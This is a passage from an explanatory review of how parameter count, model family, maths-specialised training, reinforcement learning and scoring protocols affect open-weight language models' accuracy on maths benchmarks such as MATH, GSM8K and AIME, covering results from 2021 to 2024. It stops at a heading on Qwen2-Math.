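# Model size, maths specialisation and mathematical accuracy in open-weight language models

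## What is being compared: size, family, specialisation and accuracy

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Some developers offer their models only through a paid service (closed models), while others publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone can download and run it (open-weight models). An open-weight release usually comes in several sizes, and some developers add versions trained specially for mathematics. Anyone who wants correct mathematics must therefore choose between a larger model, a specialised one and a closed one. Most of the evidence on that choice is in tables of test scores, which are easy to misread without knowing what the developers held fixed and how they scored the answers.

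### Parameters and training

A model's size is its parameter count, the number of weights that training adjusts. A 7B model has seven billion. A dense model uses every weight to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, has 128 experts and uses eight for each token. Of its 235B parameters, 22B are active for any one token, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025).

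Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters roughly determine how much computation each token takes. Which of two models is larger can depend on which count is used. On the 2025 AIME, a competition described below, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 70.9% and the dense Qwen3-14B scored 70.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B has twice as many total parameters as Qwen3-14B but about a fifth as many active ones. Neither count is usually available for closed models. The Qwen Team tables, for example, leave both blank for OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

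Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, which produces a base model. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports that the Qwen2.5 family was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. Instruction tuning then trains the base model on examples of requests with good responses, over a million of them for Qwen2.5. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes several answers to a question, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

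Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check a final answer. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero by sampling 16 answers to each question and rewarding correct results in the required layout. Each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ then received the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer when most others in its batch are wrong, but a batch in which every answer earns the same reward provides no training signal. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the parameter count stayed the same.

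A fair comparison of sizes has to compare models at the same training stage. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Qwen2.5 7B base model scores 49.8%. Its instruction-tuned version scores 75.5%, which is higher than the 72B base model's 62.1%.

### Families, and what still varies inside them

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases as one generation, with similar data and training. Qwen2.5 is a convenient example because it has seven dense sizes and the Qwen Team published a MATH score for each, though it is old by the standards of December 2026.

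| Parameters | Base model, MATH (%) | Instruction-tuned, MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 34.4 |
| 1.5B | 35.0 | 55.2 |
| 3B | 42.6 | 65.9 |
| 7B | 49.8 | 75.5 |
| 14B | 55.6 | 80.0 |
| 32B | 57.7 | 83.1 |
| 72B | 62.1 | 83.1 |

Accuracy rises steeply with size among the smallest models, then levels off. Among the tuned models, going from 32B to 72B does not improve accuracy on this test.

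Comparisons across developers are much harder to interpret. Among base models of nearly equal size in the same report, Mistral-7B scores 10.2% on MATH, Meta's Llama-3-8B 20.5%, Google's Gemma-2-9B 37.7% and Qwen2.5-7B 49.8%. This spread of about 40 percentage points is almost as large as the spread of about 43 points across the whole Qwen2.5 base family, whose largest model is 144 times the size of its smallest. Comparing a small model from one developer with a large one from another could therefore suggest almost any relationship between size and accuracy.

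Comparing models within a family removes much of this problem, but the amount of training text can still affect the comparison. The Qwen Team trained every Qwen3 size on over 30 trillion tokens in the first stage, which is about 50,000 tokens per parameter for the 0.6B model and under 1,000 for the 32B. A developer may also train its smaller models on less text, in which case part of the apparent effect of size is due to the difference in data.

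Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, also complicates comparisons by size. In Qwen3, only the 32B and 235B models went through the full four-stage process after pre-training. The five smaller dense models and the 30B-A3B were distilled from those two. They were first trained on the large models' written answers, then generated their own answers while training moved their probabilities for each token closer to a large model's. The Qwen Team found that this worked better than the full process and took a tenth of the computing time. The score of Qwen3-14B therefore reflects both its own size and the quality of a larger teacher.

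DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B distilled models began as maths-specialised Qwen models, while the 14B and 32B began as general ones, according to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Moving from 7B to 14B in that series therefore changes both size and specialisation.

Release date also complicates comparisons by size, because developers update some sizes and not others, often under nearly the same name. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 2025 AIME scores of 65.6% for the original Qwen3-4B and 67.3% for Qwen3-8B, a difference of only 1.7 points for twice the size. A later version of the 4B model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, scored 81.3%. The original 235B flagship scored 81.5% in its own report. If the two reports' scores are comparable, one update brought a 4B model almost level with a model nearly sixty times larger.

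Comparing models within a family is the best control that published scores offer, but it is still some way from an experiment in which only size changes. The findings may also not hold for other families. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation research, notes that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models. Some caution is needed here because so much of the evidence comes from Qwen.

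### General, maths-specialised and reasoning models

A general chat model is tuned to follow instructions on all subjects. A maths-specialised model has had extra pre-training, tuning or reinforcement learning mainly on mathematics. Their accuracy on maths can differ greatly even when they are the same size. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives MATH scores of 52.9% for the general Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 75.1% for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct.

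The distinction between general and specialised models has never been clear, however. For the next generation, the Qwen Team added the training data of its maths-specialised models to that of its general ones, and the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 75.5%. "General" describes a model's intended use, so a general model may still have been trained on a great deal of mathematics.

A reasoning model is trained to write out long working before it answers. It can try an approach, check it and start again, which uses many more tokens. DeepSeek built a chat model, V3, and a reasoning model, R1, on the same base. DeepSeek-AI report that the chat model scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME and the reasoning model 79.8%. Qwen3 models give a clearer comparison because the same weights can work either way. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 81.5% on the 2025 AIME with its thinking mode on and 24.7% with it off. That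 gap is larger than the one between the smallest and largest tuned models in the table above, although those models took a different test.

These labels can overlap. DeepSeek's distilled 7B is a reasoning model that grew out of a maths-specialised one.

### The tests

Four kinds of test recur in this literature:

- GSM8K consists of school word problems that need a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH has 5,000 test problems from competitions, sorted into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Calculus and statistics are not among the seven. Many developers use a 500-problem subset, MATH-500.
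- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong school students, with 30 questions a year over two papers.
- Subject-labelled tests attach a field such as calculus or statistics to each question, so that a researcher can score each field separately.

Scores on AIME exams from different years are not interchangeable. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports large differences between years in scores on exams from 1983 to 2025. Any of these tests can also be contaminated, meaning that its questions appear in a model's training data.

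### Ways of scoring

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. There are therefore several ways to score its answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main ones formally.

Single-answer accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one attempt is right. Careful evaluators estimate it by averaging over many attempts. In a majority vote, the model answers, say, eight times and submits its most frequent final answer, even if that answer doesn't have more than half of the votes. In best-of-n, a separate scoring model rates n answers and submits the one it rates highest. Accuracy can fall as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong answer that the scoring model overrates. Pass@k is more lenient than all of these because it counts a question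 as solved if any of k answers is correct, even though someone without the answer key could not tell which one.

The choice of scoring method changes scores by as much as a change of model does. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scores 85.9% on MATH with single answers, 88.6% with a vote of eight and 89.8% with best-of-eight. In the same report, Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct scores 69.4% with single answers and 75.3% with a vote of eight, just above the 7B version's 75.1% with single answers. Comparing those last two scores makes a nearly fivefold difference in size appear to make no difference. Pass@k distorts comparisons more. The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) scores 27.7% on the 2024 AIME with single answers and 56.5% when one correct answer out of eight is enough.

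Even two single-answer scores may not be comparable. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 1.5B or 7B parameters and found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, shifted accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters shifted it by up to 8 points. Hariri and colleagues conclude that an accuracy figure means little without its full protocol, including the prompt, the sampling settings, the length limit and the rule for choosing an answer.

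When a test generates several randomised versions of each problem, accuracy can be measured in two ways. Average accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly across all versions, while effective accuracy is the share of problems for which the model gets every version right.

### Sampling error

A test is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions it is

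$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Each of the 30 AIME questions is worth 3.3 points. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, about 9 points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from roughly 32% to 68%. At the same accuracy on the 5,000 questions of MATH, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

When two models are compared, their standard errors combine. The 3.1-point gap between the tuned 14B and 32B models in the table is about four times the combined error, so it is almost certainly real. The 1.7-point gap between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on AIME is equivalent to half a question. Miller recommends comparing models question by question where possible, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models and part of the noise cancels. Someone who has only two published averages can't do this.

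Sampling many answers to each question removes only part of the uncertainty in a score, because the questions stay the same. The Qwen Team average 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME questions, which nearly removes the luck of individual answers. For a reasoning model tested this way, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a spread between repeated evaluations of 1.8 points with 16 answers per question and 0.7 with 64. The 0.7 measures how well the evaluation repeats on these questions, not how well the score would hold on new ones. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from hopeless to trivial, unlimited resampling removes two thirds of the variance. Applied to AIME, that lowers the standard error from 9 points to about 5 at best.

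The standard error formula also fails for scores near 0% or 100%, which matters now that strong models come close to full marks on some tests. A model with 30 right out of 30 gets a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows by simulation that the usual intervals are too narrow on small tests, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

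In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) gave 20 reasoning models four 30-question contests and collected 80 answers per question from each model. Rankings from a single answer per question agreed only partly with the ranking from all 80. Even with the best ranking methods, roughly one pair of models in ten came out in the wrong order on most of the contests.

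Splitting a test by subject leaves fewer questions behind each score. MATH has around 700 questions per subject, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points at 50% accuracy. MATH-500 has around 70 per subject, which raises the standard error to about 6 points. The gap between a model's algebra and geometry scores has to be well above these standard errors to show that the model is better at algebra.

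Randomised versions of a problem do not solve the shortage. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a 1.5B maths-specialised model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of GSM8K questions from templates. Scores varied by 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants each of ten templates. Success on variants of the same problem was strongly correlated (about 0.74), so ten variants carry about as much information as 1.3 separate problems.

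## 2021 to 2023: forecasts from size, and the first maths-trained models

The 2021 papers that introduced MATH and GSM8K also estimated how large a model would need to be to do well on them. These estimates were far too high. Much smaller models passed the target scores within about two years, mostly because of better training data. Comparing these models gave the first measurements of how much accuracy comes from size and how much from data.

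### The 2021 extrapolations

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They first trained each model on AMPS, a collection of about 100,000 Khan Academy problems and 5 million computer-generated exercises. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples of the task itself) using MATH's 7,500 training problems. Accuracy rose slowly with size, from 5.4% at 0.1B parameters to 6.2% at 0.3B, 6.4% at 0.7B and 6.9% at 1.5B.

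To extrapolate, they assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points. The 15-fold increase from 0.1B to 1.5B added 1.5 points, which is about 1.28 points per tenfold increase. Reaching 40%, roughly the score of a PhD student who did not especially like mathematics, would then take

$$1.5 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{(40 - 6.9)/1.28} \approx 10^{35} \text{ parameters}$$

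Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that progress on MATH would need new algorithms.

Four scores between 5% and 7% are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation. If the smallest and largest models' scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 1.5-point gain is about 0.6 to 2.4 points. A gain of 2.4 points would lower the estimate to about $10^{25}$, which is still impractical.

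The same experiments showed that data could substitute for size. GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, scored 5.2% at 13B after fine-tuning on MATH but without AMPS. The 0.1B GPT-2 with AMPS scored 5.4%, so the extra maths data made up for about a 130-fold difference in parameters. This ratio overstates the benefit of the data, because size made almost no difference to accuracy and even a tiny gain from data therefore matched a huge increase in size.

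GSM8K's school word problems were easier, and size helped more. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models from 3B to 175B on about 7,500 training problems. The 6B model solved 20.6% of the test problems and the 175B model about 34%, a gain of roughly 9 points per tenfold increase in size. Also assuming a log-linear trend, they estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80%. They thought the 175B model would probably need at least 100 times as much training data to reach the same score.

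They proposed an early form of best-of-n in which a second model, called a verifier, scores the solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned model, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained the verifier to predict the label. With 100 solutions to choose from on each test problem, a 6B model with a 6B verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175B model, so the verifier improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

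Using the verifier with a 6B model meant writing 100 solutions per problem, which takes more computation than writing one with a 175B model. The verifier gave no benefit when the training set was small. Accuracy also began to fall once the verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from, as can happen with best-of-n.

### How the forecasts failed

The MATH forecast held for 15 months, until June 2022, when Google's Minerva, described below, scored 43.4% with 62B parameters and a majority vote. Later models passed 40% with a single answer per problem and far fewer parameters. The 3B base model of Qwen2.5, for example, scores 42.6%.

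Forecasters who used other methods were also surprised. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, had commissioned forecasts of progress on it in 2021. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) reported that progress had been much faster than the forecasters predicted. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the first year's result lay in the far right tail of the forecasters' predicted distributions, and experts had underestimated progress too. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked forecasters on the website Metaculus a similar question with a deadline of January 2025, and the answer turned out to be 94.8%.

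Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, reached 81.5% on GSM8K with a 1.3B model and a 1.3B verifier, which together had nearly four million times fewer parameters than the forecast. They fine-tuned on 12.3 million problems with Python solutions, about 1,600 times as many problems as GSM8K's training set contains. GPT-3.5 generated all of this data, so the result depended on a stronger model, although the small pair scored higher than GPT-3.5's 77.4%.

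Both forecasts extrapolated from model size alone, with the training data and the method of answering held fixed. Developers went on to change all three. Both groups had made their estimates conditional on the trend continuing, and they rightly used them to argue for looking beyond size.

### Maths text against size

Minerva makes it possible to compare the effects of model size and maths training, because Google trained it from an existing general model, PaLM, at three sizes. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, continued PaLM's pre-training on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, mixed with a little general text. They preserved the formulae, which ordinary web processing often strips out. Each Minerva model has the same number of parameters as the PaLM model it was built on, so the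 difference between their scores measures the effect of the extra training.

| Parameters | Further training (tokens) | PaLM, MATH (%) | Minerva, MATH (%) | PaLM, GSM8K (%) | Minerva, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 164B | 1.5 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 16.2 |
| 62B | 109B | 4.4 | 27.6 | 33.0 | 52.4 |
| 540B | 26B | 8.8 | 33.6 | 56.5 | 58.8 |

Training on maths text raised accuracy on MATH more than increasing model size did. It added 12.6 points at 8B and 24.8 at 540B, whereas going from PaLM 8B to PaLM 540B added 7.3. Minerva 8B therefore outscored PaLM 540B, a general model more than sixty times its size. On a set of 272 undergraduate science and maths problems, Minerva 8B and PaLM 540B scored about the same, at 7.7% and 7.1%.

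On GSM8K, by contrast, PaLM gained 52 points from size, and the maths text added only 2.3 points at 540B. This is probably because GSM8K's word problems use ordinary language and simple arithmetic, which a large general model has already learned, while competition problems rely on notation and techniques that are rare in general text.

Size still helped after the maths training, and on MATH it helped more than before. Minerva's score rose by 19.5 points from 8B to 540B, while PaLM's rose by 7.3. Minerva's gain probably understates the effect of size, because its 540B model received less than a sixth as much further training as its 8B model. Extrapolated with the 2021 method, PaLM's trend reaches 40% on MATH at about $10^{19}$ parameters and Minerva's at about $2 \times 10^{12}$, so the effect of size on accuracy depends heavily on the training data.

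To see what the larger model did better, Lewkowycz and colleagues also examined 216 problems on which the 8B and 62B models each had a clear majority answer but only one was right. The 62B model was right on 201 of these, where the 8B model's errors were mostly faulty reasoning (82) or faulty calculation (70), and only 16 came from using an incorrect fact. In a sample of the 62B model's correct answers, about 8% had flawed working, and the share was 30% at the hardest level.

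Voting raised scores by as much as increasing model size did. With 256 answers per problem, the 62B model's score rose from 27.6% to 43.4%, compared with 33.6% for the 540B model with single answers. The 540B model reached 50.3% with 64 answers.

Google did not release Minerva's weights. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published an open-weight equivalent at 7B and 34B. They started from Code Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on program code, and continued its pre-training on a 55-billion-token collection of papers, web mathematics and mathematical code.

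| Model | Parameters | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 7B | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Llemma | 7B | 18.0 | 36.4 |
| Minerva | 8B | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| Code Llama | 34B | 12.2 | 29.6 |
| Llemma | 34B | 25.0 | 51.5 |
| Minerva | 62B | 27.6 | 52.4 |

Llemma 7B beat Minerva 8B on both MATH and GSM8K, and Llemma 34B came close to Minerva 62B with little more than half the parameters. Llemma 7B's lead on MATH came more from its stronger base model than from better maths data. Its base, Code Llama 7B, started 3 points above Minerva's base, PaLM 8B, and maths training added 13.5 points to Code Llama and 12.6 to PaLM. The gains differed more on GSM8K, where maths training added 26 points to Code Llama and 12 to PaLM.

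Llemma 7B also outscored Code Llama 34B on both tests, so maths training outweighed a nearly fivefold difference in size. As with Minerva, the larger model had less maths training, with 50 billion tokens for Llemma 34B and 200 billion for Llemma 7B. Llemma 34B had no advantage in writing computer-checked proofs in the language Lean, where it proved 25.8% of the test statements and Llemma 7B proved 26.2%. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit, which may have favoured the smaller, faster model.

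Models trained on mathematical web pages may have seen the test problems during training, a problem known as contamination. Azerbayev and colleagues searched their training data for any run of 30 tokens that also appeared in a test problem, and found matches for about 7% of MATH problems. The 34B model did no better on those problems overall than on the rest. At the hardest level, it solved 6.1% of the matched problems and 6.4% of the others. Lewkowycz and colleagues had earlier tested Minerva by changing the wording or numbers of twenty problems it had solved, and found no clear drop in accuracy.

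Later models overtook both. In 2024, DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5-Math extended maths-specialised training much further, until specialised models matched models ten times larger. General models also improved. The 1.5B-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scores 35.0% on MATH, slightly above Minerva 540B.

### Pre-training loss as a predictor

If both size and training text matter, a single measure that reflects both should predict accuracy better than a parameter count. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, proposed pre-training loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the loss is

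$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Better prediction means a lower loss. A developer can lower it by adding parameters or by training on more text.

They compared models from Meta's first two Llama generations on GSM8K, first with eight solved examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning on GSM8K's training set. The last column of the table shows the effect of extra tuning data, which the next subsection describes.

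| Model | Loss | Examples in prompt (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Fine-tuned with added solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1.80 | 11.0 | 35.9 | 49.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.75 | 14.6 | 41.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama 13B | 1.73 | 17.8 | 43.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 28.7 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama 33B | 1.62 | 35.6 | 54.6 | 56.5 |

Fine-tuned accuracy rises by about one point for every 0.01 drop in loss. Parameter count predicts accuracy less well. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B scores 5.7 points higher than Llama 7B because Meta trained it on more text, and it comes within 1.4 points of the first-generation 13B model. GPT-3 is a more extreme case, since it has 175B parameters but scored 34.0% after fine-tuning, less than Llama 7B.

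Adding text and adding parameters also took similar amounts of compute for similar gains in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues estimated that pre-training Llama 13B took $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ more arithmetic operations than pre-training Llama 7B, and it scored 2.3 points higher after their most extensive tuning. Llama 2 7B, which was trained on more text, took $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ more operations than Llama 7B and scored 2.1 points higher.

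Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that loss values from different model families are not strictly comparable, because developers measure loss on their own text and have their own ways of splitting it into tokens. They therefore fitted no formula. They also could not place maths-trained models such as Minerva on the same scale, because loss measured on mathematical text is not comparable with loss on general text.

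Later research gives the idea mixed support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that loss predicts performance on downstream tasks whatever the model's size or amount of training data. On some tasks, performance stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a threshold. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) does not always bring better performance, and that the relationship can change with the training text, the text used to measure loss, or the task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a count in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale, but concludes that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities.

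Loss is probably most useful for comparing base models trained on similar text. It cannot account for changes made after pre-training, which produced much of the later progress. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, gained most of its AIME accuracy during reinforcement learning.

### Tuning data and the first same-size pairs

Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on fractions of GSM8K's training set to measure the effect of the amount of data. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling added a similar number of points. Better models gained much less per doubling. Between an eighth of the data and all of it, Llama 7B gained about 6 points per doubling and Llama 2 70B about 2.

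The 70B model scored 56.8% with eight examples in its prompt and 63.2% after fine-tuning on the full training set. Fine-tuning on only a thirty-second of the data lowered its accuracy to 27.4% at best. Lewkowycz and colleagues had found a related effect in 2022, when fine-tuning on MATH improved PaLM but not Minerva. A small set of solved problems adds less to a model that has learned more mathematics in pre-training.

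New problems are expensive to write, so Yuan and colleagues generated new solutions to existing ones. They sampled 100 solutions per problem from each fine-tuned model, discarded the wrong ones, and kept one for each distinct sequence of equations. Pooling the solutions from the four 7B and 13B models gave about 104,000 training examples. With these examples, Llama 7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 49.3%, while Llama 2 70B's fell from 63.2% to 62.3%.

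The added solutions also narrowed the gaps between models. The two 7B models were 5.7 points apart after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 1 point apart with the added solutions. Yuan and colleagues suggested that with enough tuning data, size might again predict accuracy better than loss. Their results give slight support for this but are inconclusive, because GSM8K has only about 1,000 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and because size and loss rank these five models in almost the same order.

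Alibaba also tuned its first maths-specialised Qwen models on maths problems. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes two tuned versions of each of the 7B and 14B base models, one for general chat (Qwen-Chat) and one trained on mathematical instructions (Math-Qwen-Chat). The results are an early direct comparison of general and specialised models of the same size. The tests include Math401, which covers arithmetic, and Math23K, which consists of Chinese school problems.

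| Model | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Math401 (%) | Math23K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Chat 7B | 50.3 | 6.8 | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Math-Qwen-Chat 7B | 62.5 | 17.2 | 80.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen-Chat 14B | 60.1 | 18.4 | 70.1 | 67.0 |
| Math-Qwen-Chat 14B | 69.8 | 24.2 | 85.0 | 78.4 |

Specialisation raised accuracy at least as much as doubling the model's size on three of the four tests. On MATH, the specialised 7B model and the general 14B model were about level. Their scores differed by 1.2 points, which is well within the sampling error for the 500-problem subset that Bai and colleagues used. Specialising helped less at 14B than at 7B on every test, which is consistent with what Yuan and colleagues found for tuning data.

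The MATH gains are smaller when measured against the base models. With four solved examples in the prompt, the 7B base model scored 11.6% and the 14B base model 24.8%, both well above their general chat versions. General chat tuning seems to have reduced the models' ability on competition problems. At 14B, the specialised model scored 24.2%, which only brought it back to about the base model's level, although the different prompts, and possibly different test problems, make this comparison approximate. On GSM8K, however, the specialised models beat their base models by 8 to 11 points.

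Closed models were still far ahead in 2023. Bai and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 34.1% on MATH and GPT-4 at 42.5%. A year later, the general-purpose Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 52.9%, more than twice Math-Qwen-Chat 14B's score and about 10 points above that GPT-4 result.

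## 2024: how specialised models came to match ones ten times larger

By 2024 developers had settled on making maths-specialised models by continuing an existing model's pre-training on a very large collection of mathematical text, tuning it on worked solutions and finishing with reinforcement learning. The resulting 7B models could match general models of about 70B on MATH. These scores date from 2024, and the main tests have since saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks to be ranked reliably by these tests. GSM8K was already nearly saturated in 2024, with several models above 95%, and the best score on MATH reached 94.8% by January 2025.

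### DeepSeekMath's training data

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, described a 7B model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They first trained a small text classifier to find mathematics in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its training data was 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, an existing collection of mathematical web pages, and 500,000 ordinary pages. The classifier scored 40 billion pages, and they kept the top-scoring ones, up to a total of 40 billion tokens.

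This first pass missed many pages because the examples were not varied enough. To find more, Shao and colleagues looked for websites where the classifier had selected over 10% of the pages, such as the question-and-answer site MathOverflow. They marked by hand which parts of those sites held mathematics, added the missed pages to the examples, trained a new classifier and searched again. They stopped after four rounds because they had already found nearly 98% of the material by the third. The final collection had 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens, almost seven times as much mathematical web text as was used for Minerva.

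To test the collection, they trained separate copies of a general 1.3B model on it and on three older collections, for 150 billion tokens each. Before this training, the model scored 3.0% on MATH. Training on OpenWebMath raised this to 8.9%, on Llemma's collection to 11.2% and on the new collection to 13.6%. The smaller collections repeated several times within 150 billion tokens, which put them at a disadvantage. However, the new collection was also ahead after 50 billion tokens, about one pass through Llemma's.

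The third older collection consisted mostly of research papers and barely changed the score (3.3%). A 7B model trained on papers alone got slightly worse. This is surprising, because Minerva and Llemma had both used papers. Shao and colleagues warned that they had not tested papers combined with other text or in larger models. Papers still made up 10% of DeepSeekMath's final mixture.

DeepSeekMath started from DeepSeek-Coder, a 7B model trained on program code, but the evidence for this choice is weak. A 1.3B model trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then on maths scored 15.3% on MATH and 21.9% on GSM8K. With general text in place of the code, it scored 14.4% and 19.1%. Both differences favour code, but each is less than twice its standard error.

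The main run continued DeepSeek-Coder's pre-training for 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from the new collection. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 36.2% on MATH and from 29.0% to 64.2% on GSM8K. The resulting base model beat Minerva 540B, which is 77 times larger, on both tests. Minerva scored higher on multiple-choice questions in science and technical subjects (63.9% to 56.5%), which depend more on factual knowledge. The extra training did not reduce DeepSeek-Coder's programming ability.

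Shao and colleagues then tuned the model on 776,000 problems in English and Chinese, with solutions written as worked answers, Python programs, or a combination of the two. The tuned model scored 46.8% on MATH.

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

For the last stage, Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The usual method at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to predict how much reward an answer will earn, and makes the answer more likely if it earns more than predicted. The second model is typically about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because usually only the finished answer gets a score.

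GRPO needs no second model of this kind. It samples a group of answers to the same question and calculates the advantage $A_i$ of answer $i$ as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DeepSeek later used the same calculation for R1-Zero.

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.27, so their advantages are about 1.46, 0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. Training makes every token of the first two answers more likely and every token of the last two less likely, with the strongest push on the first. An answer's advantage depends on the rest of its group, so the answer with a reward of 0.6 would have a negative advantage if the other three had received 0.9.

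Training maximises a total to which token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

$$\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group, and subtracts a penalty $\beta D$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, usually the tuned model from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

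DeepSeekMath trained on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, with 64 answers to each. A reward model trained to tell correct solutions from wrong ones scored the answers. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese school test, although this stage used no CMATH questions.

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy under majority voting but not pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The model was therefore answering correctly more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. Shao and colleagues concluded that its fundamental abilities had probably not improved, and suspected this was partly because they had reused questions from the tuning stage.

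The specialised 7B model scored 19 points higher on MATH than DeepSeek's general 67B chat model, which scored 32.6% despite being nearly ten times its size. The 7B model was also close to GPT-4, which Shao and colleagues list at 52.9%. However, it had clear gaps in geometry, and in an informal trial it could not handle problems about triangles and ellipses.

GRPO spread quickly. The Qwen Team used it for both its general and maths-specialised models. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) cites several later variants, such as Tree Relative Policy Optimization and Multi-Layer GRPO.

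### Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math

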